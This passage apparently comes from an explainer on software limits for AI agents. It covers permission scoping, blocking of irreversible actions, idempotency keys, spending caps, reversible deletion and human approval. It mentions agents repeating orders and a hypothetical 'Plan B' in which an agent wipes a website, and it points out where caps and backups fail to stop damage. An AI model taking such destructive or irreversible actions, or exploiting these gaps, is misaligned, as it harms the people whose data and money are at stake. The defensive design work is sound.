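Software outside the model can restrict an agent no matter how the model interprets "harmlessly". Kovalenko and Redchych describe a system called Progent, which gives each command only the permissions it needs, and another called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. They also describe *idempotency keys*, which some shops and banks accept. These are labels that let the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. In a study they cite, advanced agents often repeated an order or other change when they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had worked, and the keys cut the rate from 28% to 4%.

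Someone has to set such limits before the job starts, and the limits can block legitimate work. For example, an agent that can't delete anything can't clear a disk. But permission to delete duplicates usually also lets it delete the contract, because both are files in the same folders. Tool labels could help the software tell safe commands from dangerous ones, but Kovalenko and Redchych note that the labels in common use are only advisory and often too vague.

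A cap on money or time protects against waste more than against damage, because the most destructive plan is often one of the cheapest. A $100 limit on the agent's payment card would stop it from renting far too many computers to repair the website. But neither that limit nor a one-hour deadline would stop Plan B, which wipes the site in 20 minutes for $20.

Making steps reversible gives better protection against damage. Instead of deleting files, the agent could move them to another disk for 30 days, since a recycling folder on the same server frees no space. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing 400 gigabytes for a month costs $8, which is trivial compared with a lost contract. Moving files fails as a safeguard if the agent can also erase the second disk, and emails and payments can't be reversed this way. For actions like these, the harness can require a person's approval, though this adds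 delay and more questions.

The limits can also depend on the situation. Before a deletion, a short program can check whether an identical copy of the file exists elsewhere, without having to recognise the file as, say, a contract. If duplicates take up 300 of the 400 gigabytes, the agent can clear those without asking anyone, and the manager need only decide about the other 100.
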